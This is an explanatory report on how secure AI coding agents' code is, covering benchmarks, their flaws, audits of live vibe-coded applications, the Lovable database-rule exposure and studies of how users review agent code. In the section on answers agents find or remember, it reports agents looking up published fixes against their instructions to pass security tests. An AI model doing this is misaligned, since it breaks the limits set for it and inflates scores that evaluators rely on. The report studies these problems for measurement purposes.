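| Claude Fable 5 | 59.8 / 19.0 / 32 (Claude Code) | 72.6 / 29 / 40 |

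Cursor made almost no difference to the security of code from Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and improved it for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but with Gemini 3 Pro it did worse than Claude Code. *GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record with Cursor, not Codex* (Plate, 2026) bases the record on the joint rate of working and secure code. Cursor got 22 percentage points more of the tasks working than Codex did, but its joint rate was less than two points higher. Nearly all of the additional working code was therefore vulnerable, and a larger share of GPT-5.5's working code was secure with Codex.

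Changing the harness can matter as much as changing the model. Moving Fable 5 from Claude Code to Cursor raised its joint rate by ten points, while moving from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 within Claude Code raised it by four. The League's record for a given month therefore depends partly on which combinations of model and harness Endor Labs had tested by then.

### Why LSCBench and the League give different scores

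Fable 5.1's joint rate of 37.4% in September and Fable 5's 25.1% on LSCBench in October do not fit on one scale. Two agents appear in both sets of results, which makes the differences easier to see:

| Agent | LSCBench: functional / joint / secure share | League: functional / joint / secure share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 / 25.1 / 28 | 59.8 / 19.0 / 32 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1 / 24.7 / 28 | 67.6 / 20.1 / 30 |

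Both agents produced working code for far more tasks on LSCBench than in the League. For Fable 5, some of the difference comes from the 38 solutions Endor Labs removed. Endor Labs removed only one of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions, so most of that agent's gap must have other causes, such as differences between the tasks. League tasks are all in Python, while LSCBench covers seven languages and includes many scenarios its designers chose for their difficulty. LSCBench's requests describe the missing code in great detail, although the agent never sees the tests.

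The similar secure shares do not necessarily confirm each other, because the League's instruction includes following security best practices, while LSCBench's main test includes nothing about security. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence about security to their requests, the joint rates of most of the models they retested rose sharply. If the League's instruction has a similar effect, its tasks must be harder to secure than LSCBench's, and the two shares are close only because these differences offset each other. LSCBench is the closer match for a user who says nothing about security. The League is more useful for tracking change over time, because its tasks and instruction stay the same.

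A smaller study with a different setup found a similar gap. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that Ilya Kabanov tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models on 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. Checkmarx, another company that sells application security products, paid for the work but said it had no part in the test design or the conclusions. The models produced working code for 83% to 95% of the tasks, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Their code was both working and secure for 24% to 36% of the tasks. For each model, the share of working code that was also secure was therefore at least 25% (24 ÷ 95) and at most 43% (36 ÷ 83).

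## How far can the benchmark scores be trusted?

The exact percentages in these benchmarks are less reliable than the gap they show between working code and secure code. Designers pick tasks where a mistake is likely, some tests reject secure solutions, and agents sometimes find or remember the published fix. Most scores are based on a single attempt per task, and some of the organisations behind the benchmarks have commercial interests. Some of these problems make agents look worse than they are, and others better.

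### Tasks where something once went wrong

SusVibes and LSCBench contain only features that have had a vulnerability, so their failure rates do not apply directly to ordinary features. To convert them into a rate for ordinary features, researchers would need to know how often an ordinary feature offers the same opportunity for a mistake, which neither benchmark measures.

Suppose the answer is one feature in 20. In the League, 57% of Fable 5.1's working solutions were vulnerable, so the rate across all its working features would be:

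0.05 × 0.57 ≈ 2.9%

This sounds much less alarming, but the risk grows with the number of features. If mistakes are independent, an application with 50 such features has about a 76% chance of containing at least one of these vulnerabilities. The one in 20 is invented, and a different guess would change both results considerably.

The tasks are not a random sample of vulnerabilities either. Zhao and colleagues reasonably argue that developers' real mistakes are more representative than flaws inserted for a test. But their sources contain only flaws that somebody found and fixed, so any that are hard to notice are probably underrepresented. Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases when they drew 226 of 536 suitable public vulnerabilities, and their experts then prioritised the most severe types of weakness in each language.

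The benchmarks deliberately use tasks where the original human code fails the security tests, so the scores cannot show whether agents do worse than programmers. Neither team included a control group of ordinary features, which would at least have shown how much this selection affects the scores. However, the selection does not favour any particular model, because neither team chose tasks based on how the tested models performed.

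### Tests that accept only one fix

Developers who fix a flaw often write a test for their own solution, and that test may reject other secure solutions. One SusVibes task comes from Jinja, a library that fills in web page templates. Its security test required the error message "Spaces are not allowed". Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a broader check than the developers' own, and it rejected the hostile input, but the code failed the test because it worded the error differently. *Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) identifies 21 of the original 200 tasks as overly strict and excludes them from the scores.

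The five engineers who reviewed the same 200 tasks for Zhao and colleagues judged 6.5% of the security tests to be tied to the developers' implementation. Another 44.0% checked the right property but might reject some unusual secure solutions, and the remaining 49.5% had neither problem. Some tests may still depend on particular solutions after the engineers' revision. Wu and colleagues found that a Django test in the public SusVibes code checks whether the program calls a certain protective function, although a program could be secure without calling it.

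The League scores are still based on the tasks from before this revision. Excluding 21 tasks removes the worst cases, but many tests from the 44% group probably remain, so the League's security scores may be somewhat too low.

Endor Labs has also wrongly scored solutions as secure. Its early method counted how many tests failed without checking which ones. In a task from the image library Pillow, a solution failed the only security test but still counted as secure because its total failures stayed within the three allowed. Endor Labs corrected this in June by checking the result of each relevant security test.

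Wu and colleagues replaced the keyword-matching tests that LSCBench had inherited, then ran two controls on 762 candidate tasks. The first control applied the real fix and passed every task. The second changed nothing, so it should have failed both kinds of test on every task. It failed both on 754 tasks, and the team dropped the seven scenarios that contained the other eight.

These controls confirm that each task has a solution and that an agent cannot pass by doing nothing. They do not show that the tests accept every secure design, but the models' solutions provide some evidence that they do. In a task from libheif, another image library, the agent had to write code that follows references from one image to the next. The original code crashed when there were no references. Five models avoided the crash, some by stopping at an empty list and one by returning zero, and all five passed.

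A sound test can still be unfair if the request points towards the flaw. In a task from syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software, the agent had to write a settings section containing a key and a password. According to the request, this section appears in the tool's printed configuration and reports. The developers' fix keeps both values out of those outputs. All six models wrote code that prints the password, so the task counts as vulnerable for each model. A careful programmer might have hidden the password anyway, but the wording gave the agent a reason to print it. A second expert reviewed 30 of LSCBench's 450 tasks and agreed with the first on just over 93% of them, so the full set probably contains a few more debatable cases.

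### Answers that agents find or remember

The fixes for these tasks are public, and some agents have looked them up. In early League runs, agents retrieved the developers' solution from the web or from the project's history, which their instructions prohibited them from using. In the worst case, Compagna confirmed that one agent did this on 163 of 200 tasks, and removing those solutions cut its joint pass rate from 64% to 1.5%. The three highest security scores on SusVibes's public leaderboard, between 36% and 48%, fell to between 1.5% and 5.6%.

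Zhao and colleagues now remove the project history, and Endor Labs has tightened its instructions, after which such cases became rare. The problem also occurs outside security benchmarks. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that its AI testing centre saw agents on SWE-bench Verified consult newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair.

Even when files are hidden, a model can reproduce a fix from its training data. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model recovered existing answers on 38 of the 200 tasks, 33 of them from memory. In a task from NumPy, a library for numerical computing, it reproduced 34 lines of the developers' fix character for character after reading one file. In another task, it cited a CVE number that appeared nowhere in the request or the project. In its June review, Endor Labs attributed 137 of 182 confirmed cases across the League to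 memory.

Endor Labs acknowledges that human programmers also rely on things they have seen before, but it removes remembered solutions to measure whether an agent can work out a secure one from the code in front of it. This measure is also more useful to a vibe coder, because a new application has no published fix for the agent to remember.

In September, Compagna published scores for three models both ways. Each cell gives the functional pass rate, the joint pass rate and the share of working code that is secure, in percent.

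| Model in Claude Code | Remembered solutions counted | Remembered solutions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 77.1 / 31.8 / 41 | 60.3 / 19.6 / 32 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.2 / 46.4 / 50 | 73.7 / 32.4 / 44 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.9 / 41.3 / 44 | 87.2 / 37.4 / 43 |

Which model leads on security depends on whether remembered solutions count. Opus 5 has the highest joint rate if they do, and Fable 5.1 has the highest if they don't. Because the stricter score counts every remembered solution as a failure, Opus 5's joint rate without help from memory is probably between 32.4% and 46.4%.

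Identifying remembered solutions also takes judgement. Automatic checks flag suspicious solutions, and a language model decides which ones count. Fable 5's count rose from 38 in June to 40 in September, and Endor Labs first reported no confirmed cases for GPT-5.6 Sol but later reported one. This process can miss a remembered fix that the model didn't copy closely, or count an obvious solution that the model reached independently.

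The gap between working and secure code does not depend on these verdicts, though. Compagna reports that the reviewing model inspected 16 suspicious solutions from GPT-6 Astra and confirmed none as copied or remembered. No solutions were therefore removed, and 42% of Astra's working code was secure.

For LSCBench, Wu and colleagues removed the project history, revealing comments and compiled copies of the code, and cut off network access, but they did not exclude memorized solutions from the scores. Memorization sometimes made the code less secure. The experts read 20 failed attempts per model and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code, including its vulnerability. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model whose libheif code was vulnerable, and its function had the same structure as the flawed original.

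The experts based the 35 Java scenarios on flaws in their companies' code, which the models are less likely to have seen, so these tasks offer a rough check on how much remembering public fixes helps. Fable 5's joint pass rate was 34% on the Java tasks and about 22% on the rest, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was 16% on the Java tasks and about 27% on the rest. Remembered fixes are therefore unlikely to explain Fable 5's narrow overall lead. However, the Java tasks also involve a different mix of weaknesses, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of memory.

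This problem will grow as newer models train on more of the published fixes. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping a stable set of tasks to track progress and regularly adding others from newly disclosed vulnerabilities. Zhao and colleagues designed their process so that they could add tasks this way.

### One known flaw and one attempt

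All SusVibes tasks are in Python, and 91.9% of them cover a single type of weakness. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may be insufficient and do not cover every kind of attack. LSCBench covers seven languages, but only six of its 150 scenarios are in C++, and three of its 24 weakness types appear in just one scenario each. Neither benchmark would normally detect a new flaw elsewhere in the agent's code.

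Security tests that miss flaws make agents look safer than they are, as AutoBaxBuilder's more thorough tests showed for BaxBench. Static analysis covers more flaws, but about half of the warnings researchers checked for SecureVibeBench were false alarms.

Chance also affects the scores, because the same agent can write secure code on one attempt and vulnerable code on the next. Compagna ran one agent ten times on 20 League tasks. The standard deviation was about 4 percentage points for the functional pass rate and about 3.4 for the joint rate. From this, Compagna suggests an uncertainty of two to three points for a score on the full benchmark. Fable 5.1's lead of about three points over GPT-6 Astra is therefore too small to show which is better.

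The selection of tasks adds further uncertainty. If the League's 179 tasks were a random sample of similar tasks, the 95% margin around Fable 5.1's joint rate of 37.4% would be:

1.96 × √(0.374 × 0.626 ÷ 179) ≈ 7 percentage points

Comparisons between models are more precise than this because every model attempts the same tasks. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend running each agent several times and reporting its worst results as well as its average.

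The League's conditions have also changed. Endor Labs tightened its instructions in March. It limited runs to 40 minutes when it tested Fable 5 in June, and to an hour when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September. The limits stopped 15 of Fable 5's runs and 29 of Astra's, although 12 of Astra's unfinished solutions still passed both kinds of test. Such changes could explain a few points of the improvement since February, but probably not a rise in Claude Code's secure share from 13% to 43%.

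### Who runs the benchmarks

Some claims by Endor Labs, which sells security tools, make agents look worse than its own data do. In *AI SAST*, an August e-book promoting the firm's code scanner, Johnson (2026) writes that only 10.5% of an agent's solutions were secure. That figure matches the result for Claude 4 Sonnet in the first version of the SusVibes paper. Two months before the e-book, the firm had reported a joint pass rate of 29% for Fable 5 in Cursor (Compagna, 2026).

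The firm has also repeatedly confused percentages of all tasks with percentages of working solutions. In April, Compagna wrote that GPT-5.4 in Codex left roughly nine out of ten solutions vulnerable, but by the scores in the same report, about 72% of the working solutions were vulnerable. Endor Labs made a similar mistake about Claude Opus 4.7 that month, which changed the result by only about two percentage points.

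These errors all favour the firm's sales pitch, but they concern how it describes the scores. Endor Labs publishes both pass rates, so readers can calculate the secure share, and Haynes does so correctly on the firm's blog. The firm's reruns of the SusVibes agents support its setup but do not test the benchmark itself, because they use the same tasks. The firm now works with the SusVibes team to improve those tasks. Most SusVibes authors are at universities, but one works for HydroX AI, a company that partly funded the research.

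LSCBench has a conflict of interest because several of its authors belong to Alibaba's Qwen team, which supplied the computing power and built the tasks with Qwen3.8-Max, a model it then tested on them. Requests in the model's own style might have been easier for it to follow. Its joint rate was middling, and its 17% on the Java tasks was half of Fable 5's rate, so a large advantage is unlikely, but a small one is possible. A stronger check would be to have another model write the requests for some of the tasks and compare the scores.

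Endor Labs and the Qwen team both found that most of the working code was vulnerable. Endor Labs benefits when agents look insecure, but the Qwen team benefits when its own model looks good, so neither interest alone can explain the gap between working and secure code.

### How wrong would the tests have to be?

In LSCBench, 1,773 of the six models' 2,347 working solutions failed the security tests. For half of the working solutions to be secure, about a third of those failures (600) would have to be false. The experts' reviews give no reason to expect that many errors. It is safe to say that most of the agents' working code was vulnerable on features like these, where a security mistake is likely.

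The same claim is less certain for the League's best agents. Fable 5.1 had 156 working solutions, of which 89 failed the security tests. If only 11 of those failures were test errors, half of its working solutions would be secure, and the unrevised tests could plausibly contain that many errors. Opus 5's secure share already reaches half if remembered solutions are counted.

But even if every second failure were false, more than a quarter of Fable 5.1's working solutions would still be vulnerable.

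## How secure are vibe-coded applications that are already online?

Benchmarks such as SusVibes give an agent one feature at a time and test its code for one known flaw. An application in daily use has many features, and an attacker needs a flaw in only one. Deng and colleagues audited 200 live vibe-coded web applications and found at least one exploitable vulnerability in 182 of them (91.0%). They rated almost two-thirds of the flaws critical or high in severity. They did not audit human-written applications in the same way, so the study does not show whether programmers would have made these applications safer.

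### Finding applications that nobody labels

GitHub has no label for vibe-coded software, so Deng and colleagues searched its public repositories for traces of two popular tools. Claude Code leaves a settings folder called ".claude", and Lovable writes its name into a web page's author field. The search returned 74,800 repositories.

Such a trace shows only that somebody used the tool, perhaps once. Deng and colleagues therefore removed tutorials, projects with almost no documentation, and very small or very large projects, which left 38,078. They then read the commit histories, where many agents sign their work, for instance by listing Claude as a co-author. They kept the 9,041 applications in which an agent had signed the first commit and had written at least 90% of both the commits and the lines. The repositories they inspected below 90% still contained a good deal of human-written logic.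 A stricter cutoff would have excluded projects where people had only edited the README or updated outside libraries.

These rules establish who wrote the code but not whether anyone reviewed it. The median application has 8,254 lines in 100 files, with only 8.4 days between its first and last commits. Deng and colleagues infer from this pace that the code was probably not reviewed before launch, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from a commit history.

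About 96% of the applications are web applications, and 984 of those had a working public address. The 200 audited applications are a random sample of the 984, so the 91% figure has a margin of sampling error of about four percentage points.

### From 11,150 reports to 1,186 flaws

Two AI agents did the first round of auditing. One was GitHub Copilot, running GPT-5.3-Codex, and the other was Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both audited every application twice, using a different set of security instructions each time. The four audits often described the same flaw in different words, and some of the reports were wrong. Deng and colleagues narrowed them down in three steps:

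| Step | Reports or flaws remaining |
|---|---|
| Four AI audits of each application | 11,150 |
| Merge duplicates and keep only flaws that AI-written commits introduced | 2,125 |
| An agent checks whether a visitor's input can reach the flaw and tries a harmless probe on the live site | 1,287 |
| Two of the authors inspect the code and the site, and both must judge the flaw exploitable | 1,186 |

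The steep first drop is mainly due to duplicates. The later steps better indicate how often the AI auditors were wrong. The checking agent rejected 39% of the distinct candidates, and human reviewers rejected 8% of those that remained. Every flaw in the final count had passed a check both in the code and on the running site, which is much stronger evidence than a static analysis warning, since those are often false alarms.

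An audit can also miss flaws. To check, two security researchers who had not helped design the workflow reviewed 20 of the repositories without seeing its reports. They found nothing that it had missed, and from this Deng and colleagues estimated a miss rate below 15%. That limit covers only flaws that a human reviewer would notice. Deng and colleagues also ran the workflow on Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice application, and it found 95.7% of the known flaws. The models' training data may have included descriptions of some of those flaws, but others became public too late to be included.

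### What the flaws let a stranger do

The vulnerable applications had a median of six flaws each. Of all 1,186, Deng and colleagues rated 18.5% critical, 47.3% high and 9.4% low, using a method from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes a widely used list of web security risks. The 91% includes applications with a flaw of any severity.

The five most common of OWASP's ten categories were:

| Type of flaw | Flaws | Applications affected | Critical or high |
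|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 64.0% | 79% |
| Injection | 199 | 54.0% | 74% |
| Authentication failures | 176 | 51.5% | 71% |
| Cryptographic failures | 112 | 36.5% | 79% |
| Security misconfiguration | 108 | 36.5% | 56% |

Authentication verifies who a visitor is, and access control decides what that visitor may see or change. Injection flaws let a visitor's input run as a command or script. One audited application, a platform for a healthcare provider, had broken access control that exposed a large amount of customer information and an injection flaw that allowed an attacker to take over its server completely.

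A missing access check has no effect until someone requests another person's record. About three-quarters of the access-control flaws were in backend code, which a person trying out the site never sees.

Larger applications had more flaws, with an average of 2.1 in those with up to 5,000 lines of code and 12.4 in those with more than 20,000. One would expect this if each added feature brings a small chance of a mistake. However, flaws per thousand lines fell from 0.85 in the smallest group to 0.22 in the largest, so an application isn't safe merely because it is small. These averages are rough because the smallest group had only 15 applications and the largest had 24.

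### How far the 91% applies

The most serious limitation is the lack of a comparison with human-written applications. Deng and colleagues print OWASP's incidence rates beside their own but warn against comparing them directly, because the two datasets cover different applications and used different detection methods. Broken access control, for example, appears in 3.74% of applications in OWASP's data and 64% of those in their sample. Their search was also unusually thorough, using 2.85 billion tokens, or about 14 million per application, and the same effort might find something exploitable in many small human-written sites. A fair comparison would need the same audit of human-written applications of similar size, age and purpose.

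All the applications also had public code, which could affect the result in either direction. A company with a private repository may pay for a security review before launch, or it may assume that nobody will look. Some flaws arise only because the code is public, such as a password that the owner uploaded with it.

The sample covers only two tools, Claude Code and Lovable, and results may differ for others. Claude Code also helped audit applications it had helped write, where it might overlook its own habitual mistakes. Deng and colleagues added a second agent partly for this reason. When they analysed the two tools' applications separately, a similarly high share of each group had vulnerabilities, and the main causes were the same. They sort these causes into eight recurring failure modes.

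The applications probably also predate the strongest models in Endor Labs' rankings, which appeared in the second half of 2026. But applications stay online after better models appear, and any vulnerabilities in their code remain until somebody fixes them.

### A missing rule in sites made with Lovable

One type of access-control flaw affected many Lovable sites. A Lovable site runs mostly in the visitor's browser and stores its data with an outside service, often the database host Supabase. The browser contacts the database directly, using a key that anyone can find in the page's code. On many older websites, the browser instead sends a request to a server, where code decides what to return.

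That key need not be secret. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, explains that the key works like a project identifier as long as the database has row-level security, a set of rules about which rows of a table each visitor may read or change. In a shop's database, a rule could limit customers to orders under their own account. Without row-level security, the same key gives everyone access to all the orders. The site looks the same, because its pages request only the current customer's orders, but a stranger can send the database a request for everyone's.

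Palmer (2025) describes in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* finding this flaw on 20 March 2025 in Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into websites. The flaw exposed the email addresses of about 500 users. The next day, Palmer and a colleague scanned 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. In 170 of them (10.3%), the homepage used at least one database address with inadequate rules. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to other services.

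This rate is much lower than Deng and colleagues' 91% because the scan looked for only one kind of flaw and checked only homepages. It did not log in or follow links, so it probably missed some exposed tables. But because it was automated, it may also have counted a few tables whose owners meant them to be public.

Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, and so had a commercial interest in the finding. But on 14 April an engineer at the software company Palantir independently found the same flaw and posted about it.

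According to Palmer, Lovable first denied the problem with Linkable on social media, then deleted its posts and temporarily took the site down. It acknowledged Palmer's email about the wider problem but did not otherwise reply. On 24 April it released a security scan for its customers' projects. Palmer objects that the scan checked only whether a rule existed, so a rule that let everybody read everything could have passed. A month later, Palmer could still read Linkable's data and add a record marked as paid without paying. The CVE entry followed on 29 May.

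Lovable disputes the entry. According to the US government's page on the flaw, NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the company holds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own application. The entry *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and still listed the dispute in April 2026.

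*The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) describes Lovable as a service for customers without any technical training. These customers choose what data to collect, and only they know who should see it, but they may never have heard of row-level security and are unlikely to notice that it is missing. Palmer argues that platforms should make the secure setting the default, which would protect people who don't know what to ask for.

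In early 2026, the same omission caused a much larger exposure at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Wiz found that the site's database had no row-level security. Fortune (2026) reports that the key in the site's code gave access to about 1.5 million agents' credentials, private messages and tens of thousands of email addresses, and would also have let an outsider rewrite posts. Moltbook's creator, Matt Schlicht, had posted that he "didn't write one line of code" for it. According to SecurityBrief UK, Moltbook secured the database after Wiz reported the problem.

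### Counting CVEs that trace back to AI tools

Incidents like these reach the news because they are large or striking, so they cannot show how common such flaws are. Researchers at Georgia Tech's SSLab try to count the flaws systematically in a public tracker, *Vibe Security Radar*. They start from published vulnerabilities and look for those that AI-written code introduced.

According to its method page, Vibe Security Radar collects security advisories, which are public notices about vulnerabilities, and looks for the commit that fixed each one. It then uses git blame, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find the earlier commit that the faulty lines came from. If that commit has a co-author line, a bot's email address or another signature of one of 40 AI tools, a language model examines it alongside the fix and judges whether it caused the flaw.

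One case is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people can connect to chat services. When it downloaded a media file, it put an unchecked identifier from the chat service into the path of a temporary file. Someone who controlled the identifier could make OpenClaw write outside the temporary folder. The careless document importer had the same flaw. The Radar attributes the flawed OpenClaw code to Claude Code.

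Tracing flaws through git blame is error-prone. When Chen and colleagues ran the code for SecureVibeBench, they found that most of the commits suggested by a similar method were wrong. The Radar relies on a model's judgement instead of running the program. Georgia Tech SSLab puts the precision of its first screening at about 80%, and a second agent then investigates the remaining cases in more depth. The lab calls its numbers "a strict lower bound" but also warns that they may contain errors. They are a lower bound only if there are fewer wrong attributions than missed cases, which seems very likely.

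The monthly count of cases rose quickly in early 2026. Georgia Tech's April article *Bad Vibes* reports about 18 cases in seven months of 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* breaks the 56 down into 6 in January, 15 in February and 35 in March. By 24 March the dashboard listed 78 cases, 43 of critical or high severity.

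These numbers depend heavily on which tools leave identifiable signatures. Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the cases, but Hanqing Zhao, who works on the Radar, attributes this partly to their clear signatures. OpenAI's Codex CLI leaves no trackable mark by default, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Programmers can also erase signatures accidentally when they combine several commits into one before adding them to a project. A low count for Codex would therefore not show that it writes safer code than Claude Code.

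OpenClaw shows how many cases the Radar can miss. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao said that the project had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be heavily vibe-coded, but most of the AI traces were gone, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases. Those cases still made up more than a quarter of the Radar's total at the time, so a single project can noticeably affect the trend.

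False matches are possible too. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of AI agents' role in security fixes, notes that anyone can write anything in a commit's author details and that some tools share their names with people. A careless search could mistake commits by a programmer called Claude or Devin for an AI tool's work.

Deng and colleagues relied on the same kinds of signature, so their sample leaves out applications without them. This omission affects the 91% only if those applications are more or less secure than the others, whereas any missing signature can lower the Radar's count.

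Even with perfect signatures, the Radar could not classify most advisories, because it could trace a fix for only 24% of the 46,831 it had scanned by 24 March. It also covers only published flaws with a public fix, which excludes most private websites, including many of the kind that Lovable's customers make. Dividing 78 by the number of advisories would therefore not give AI's share of all vulnerabilities.

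Despite its name, the Radar also doesn't measure vibe coding specifically. A signature shows that an agent took part in a commit, but an expert may still have checked every line. The listed flaws include some in software very different from a shop owner's discount form whose code the owner never read. One is in wolfSSL, an encryption library, where an attacker with physical access to certain chips could disturb a calculation.

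The rise from 6 to 35 cases a month could mean that agents were writing worse code, but it would also occur if more programmers used agents that sign their commits or if researchers searched AI-written projects more closely. Separating these explanations would require knowing how much signed code people added each month and how hard others looked for flaws in it. The search for flaws has since intensified. Epoch AI counts around 2,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations in July 2026, about five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Radar counts for this period would probably rise even if AI-written code had become no less secure.

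## Do users check the code, and what happens when they do not?

A signature on a commit identifies the tool that wrote the code but does not show whether anyone read it. Logs of coding sessions are better evidence because they record how the user responded to each of the agent's replies. In SWE-chat, a large public collection of such logs, many users correct their agents frequently, even when the agent writes nearly all the code. Smaller studies suggest that users mainly check whether the program works. Static analysis gives three to four times as many security warnings per line for commits written almost entirely by agents as for other commits, but this comparison cannot show that a lack of review is the cause.

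### Who wrote each line

Baumann and colleagues built SWE-chat from session logs published by developers who had installed Entire, an open-source tool that records work with coding agents. The second version, from September 2026, contains almost 18,000 sessions by 589 users in 707 public repositories.

While a developer works, Entire saves temporary copies of the project on a separate branch. At each commit, it uses these copies to work out which lines came from the agent and which from the developer. If 150 of 200 committed lines are the agent's, its share is 75%. Agent lines that the developer deletes or rewrites before committing do not count towards that share. Code that the developer pastes from a browser chatbot would presumably count as human-written.

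Baumann and colleagues use the agent's share to sort sessions into three modes. The last two columns count security warnings per 1,000 added lines.

| Mode | Agent's share of committed lines | Share of sessions | Warnings introduced | Warnings fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 0% | 25.0% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Collaborative | Between 0% and 99% | 33.9% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Vibe coding | 99% or more | 41.1% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

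In human-only sessions, the agent explained code, helped with debugging or handled commits, but the human wrote every line that went into the project. Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to more than 50% in the most recent months.

### Four times as many warnings

Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, the static analysis tool also used in SecureVibeBench, on each project before and after every commit. They counted a warning as introduced by the commit if it appeared only in the second scan and was in a file that the commit had changed. Vibe-coded commits introduced nearly four times as many warnings per line as human-only commits and about three times as many as collaborative ones.

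The low rate for collaborative commits suggests that the agent's authorship is not the whole explanation. Averaged over all sessions, agents wrote 55.3% of the committed lines, which implies a share of about 42% in collaborative sessions. If agent lines always carried the vibe-coding rate and human lines the human-only rate, collaborative commits should have had about this many warnings per 1,000 lines:

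0.42 × 0.47 + 0.58 × 0.12 ≈ 0.27

The actual figure is 0.15. The calculation is rough because an average over sessions gives small commits as much weight as large ones. The result fits the idea that agents' code is safer when a human is working on the same files, but it also fits the possibility that the projects people hand over completely are different in kind from the others.

The rates in the table do not adjust for the kind of project or the programming language. A new web application gives Semgrep more to warn about than a change to a mature library, and the rules Semgrep applies depend on the language. The size of the commits may matter too. The rate for all commits is 0.13, which is so close to the human-only rate that vibe-coded commits can have supplied at most about 6% of the added lines. The other commits therefore seem to be much larger on average. If some of them include generated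 files or copied libraries, those lines would lower their rate even if the code people wrote was no safer.

Many of the warnings are also minor or wrong. One rule accounts for 33% of them. It flags projects that use GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs such as tests, and refer to an outside component by a version label, which the component's owner could later attach to different code. This is a real risk, but a stranger visiting the finished application cannot exploit it directly. Another 13% concern JavaScript code that joins file paths without checking them, as the careless document importer did. When Chen and colleagues read a sample of Semgrep's warnings for SecureVibeBench, about half were harmless. False alarms would distort the comparison only if they were more common in one mode than in the others. That could easily happen with the GitHub Actions rule, since new projects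 have the most need to set up automated jobs.

Semgrep also misses flaws that have no recognisable pattern. An application that never checks whether a visitor may see a record may contain no suspicious line. This kind of flaw, called broken access control, was the most common in Deng and colleagues' audit of live applications. The rate of 0.47 is therefore not an estimate of how many vulnerabilities vibe-coded projects contain.

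The users are early adopters of a new tool who agreed to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. The dataset doesn't include company projects with private code. The results can also change as the dataset grows. Between the first release in April 2026 and the second in September, the number of repositories rose from 205 to 707, Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%, and the share of agent-written code that ended up in commits rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. The ratio between vibe-coded and human-only warnings could shift just as much in the next release.

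### What users object to

In the Claude Code sessions, users objected to something in about half of all turns, interrupting the agent in 4.5% and pushing back in their next message in 45.7%. The rate was similar in all three modes. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so users had to notice most misunderstandings themselves.

The "about half" figure is approximate because a small language model classified which messages were pushback, and its labels matched human labels on 79% of test messages. Still, users do check some of the code that is mostly AI-written. Some evidently read the agent's plan before it writes anything. The step in which an agent finishes its plan and starts work makes up 0.1% of all tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption.

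Users can push back without reading the code, however. Baumann and colleagues count messages such as "this still doesn't work", which a user can write after one look at the screen. Karpathy's habit of pasting error messages back to the agent would also count. Pushback was especially common in user interface work, at 74%, where the user can see what went wrong. A missing access check on the server causes no visible fault for the user to report.

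Users who vibe coded also kept more of the agent's code, committing 65.0% of its lines compared with 55.9% in collaborative sessions. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent may have written more suitable code in the vibe-coding sessions, or the users may have examined it less.

### Few people ask about security

Watching people work gives a better idea of what they check. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then watched 14 of them use Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, on a task of their choice. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, although they had just discussed it. Only two caught a security problem that the task description had not pointed out.

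One of the two developers was building the part of a website that updates a user's profile. The agent's code took the user's identity from the request instead of the login, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending that person's ID. The developer noticed this immediately. The other developer finished the task and then asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. The remaining 12 developers either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. Neither seniority nor familiarity with AI tools distinguished these 12 from the other two.

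The study cannot give a reliable rate because it had only 14 participants and they had nothing at stake. One participant was satisfied with the result but said they would not accept it in their actual job. However, an interview about security should have made the participants more alert than usual, and most still overlooked security.

Surveys and written accounts also suggest that checking is uneven. *Vibe Coding in Practice: Motivations, Challenges, and a Future Outlook* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) collected 132 descriptions of quality checks by vibe coders, mostly from blogs and similar sources. The most common practice was skipping checks altogether, in 36% of the descriptions, while in 29% people tested or edited the code by hand. People who write about their habits online are not a representative sample of vibe coders, however.

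Professionals who do check also miss things. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh, and 99.1% had at some point accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. One bug in several years is enough to count, so the figure is a poor guide to how often this happens. A more informative result is that developers who reported reading the code carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs. The data are self-reported, however, so developers who say they read carefully might just have a higher opinion of their own work.

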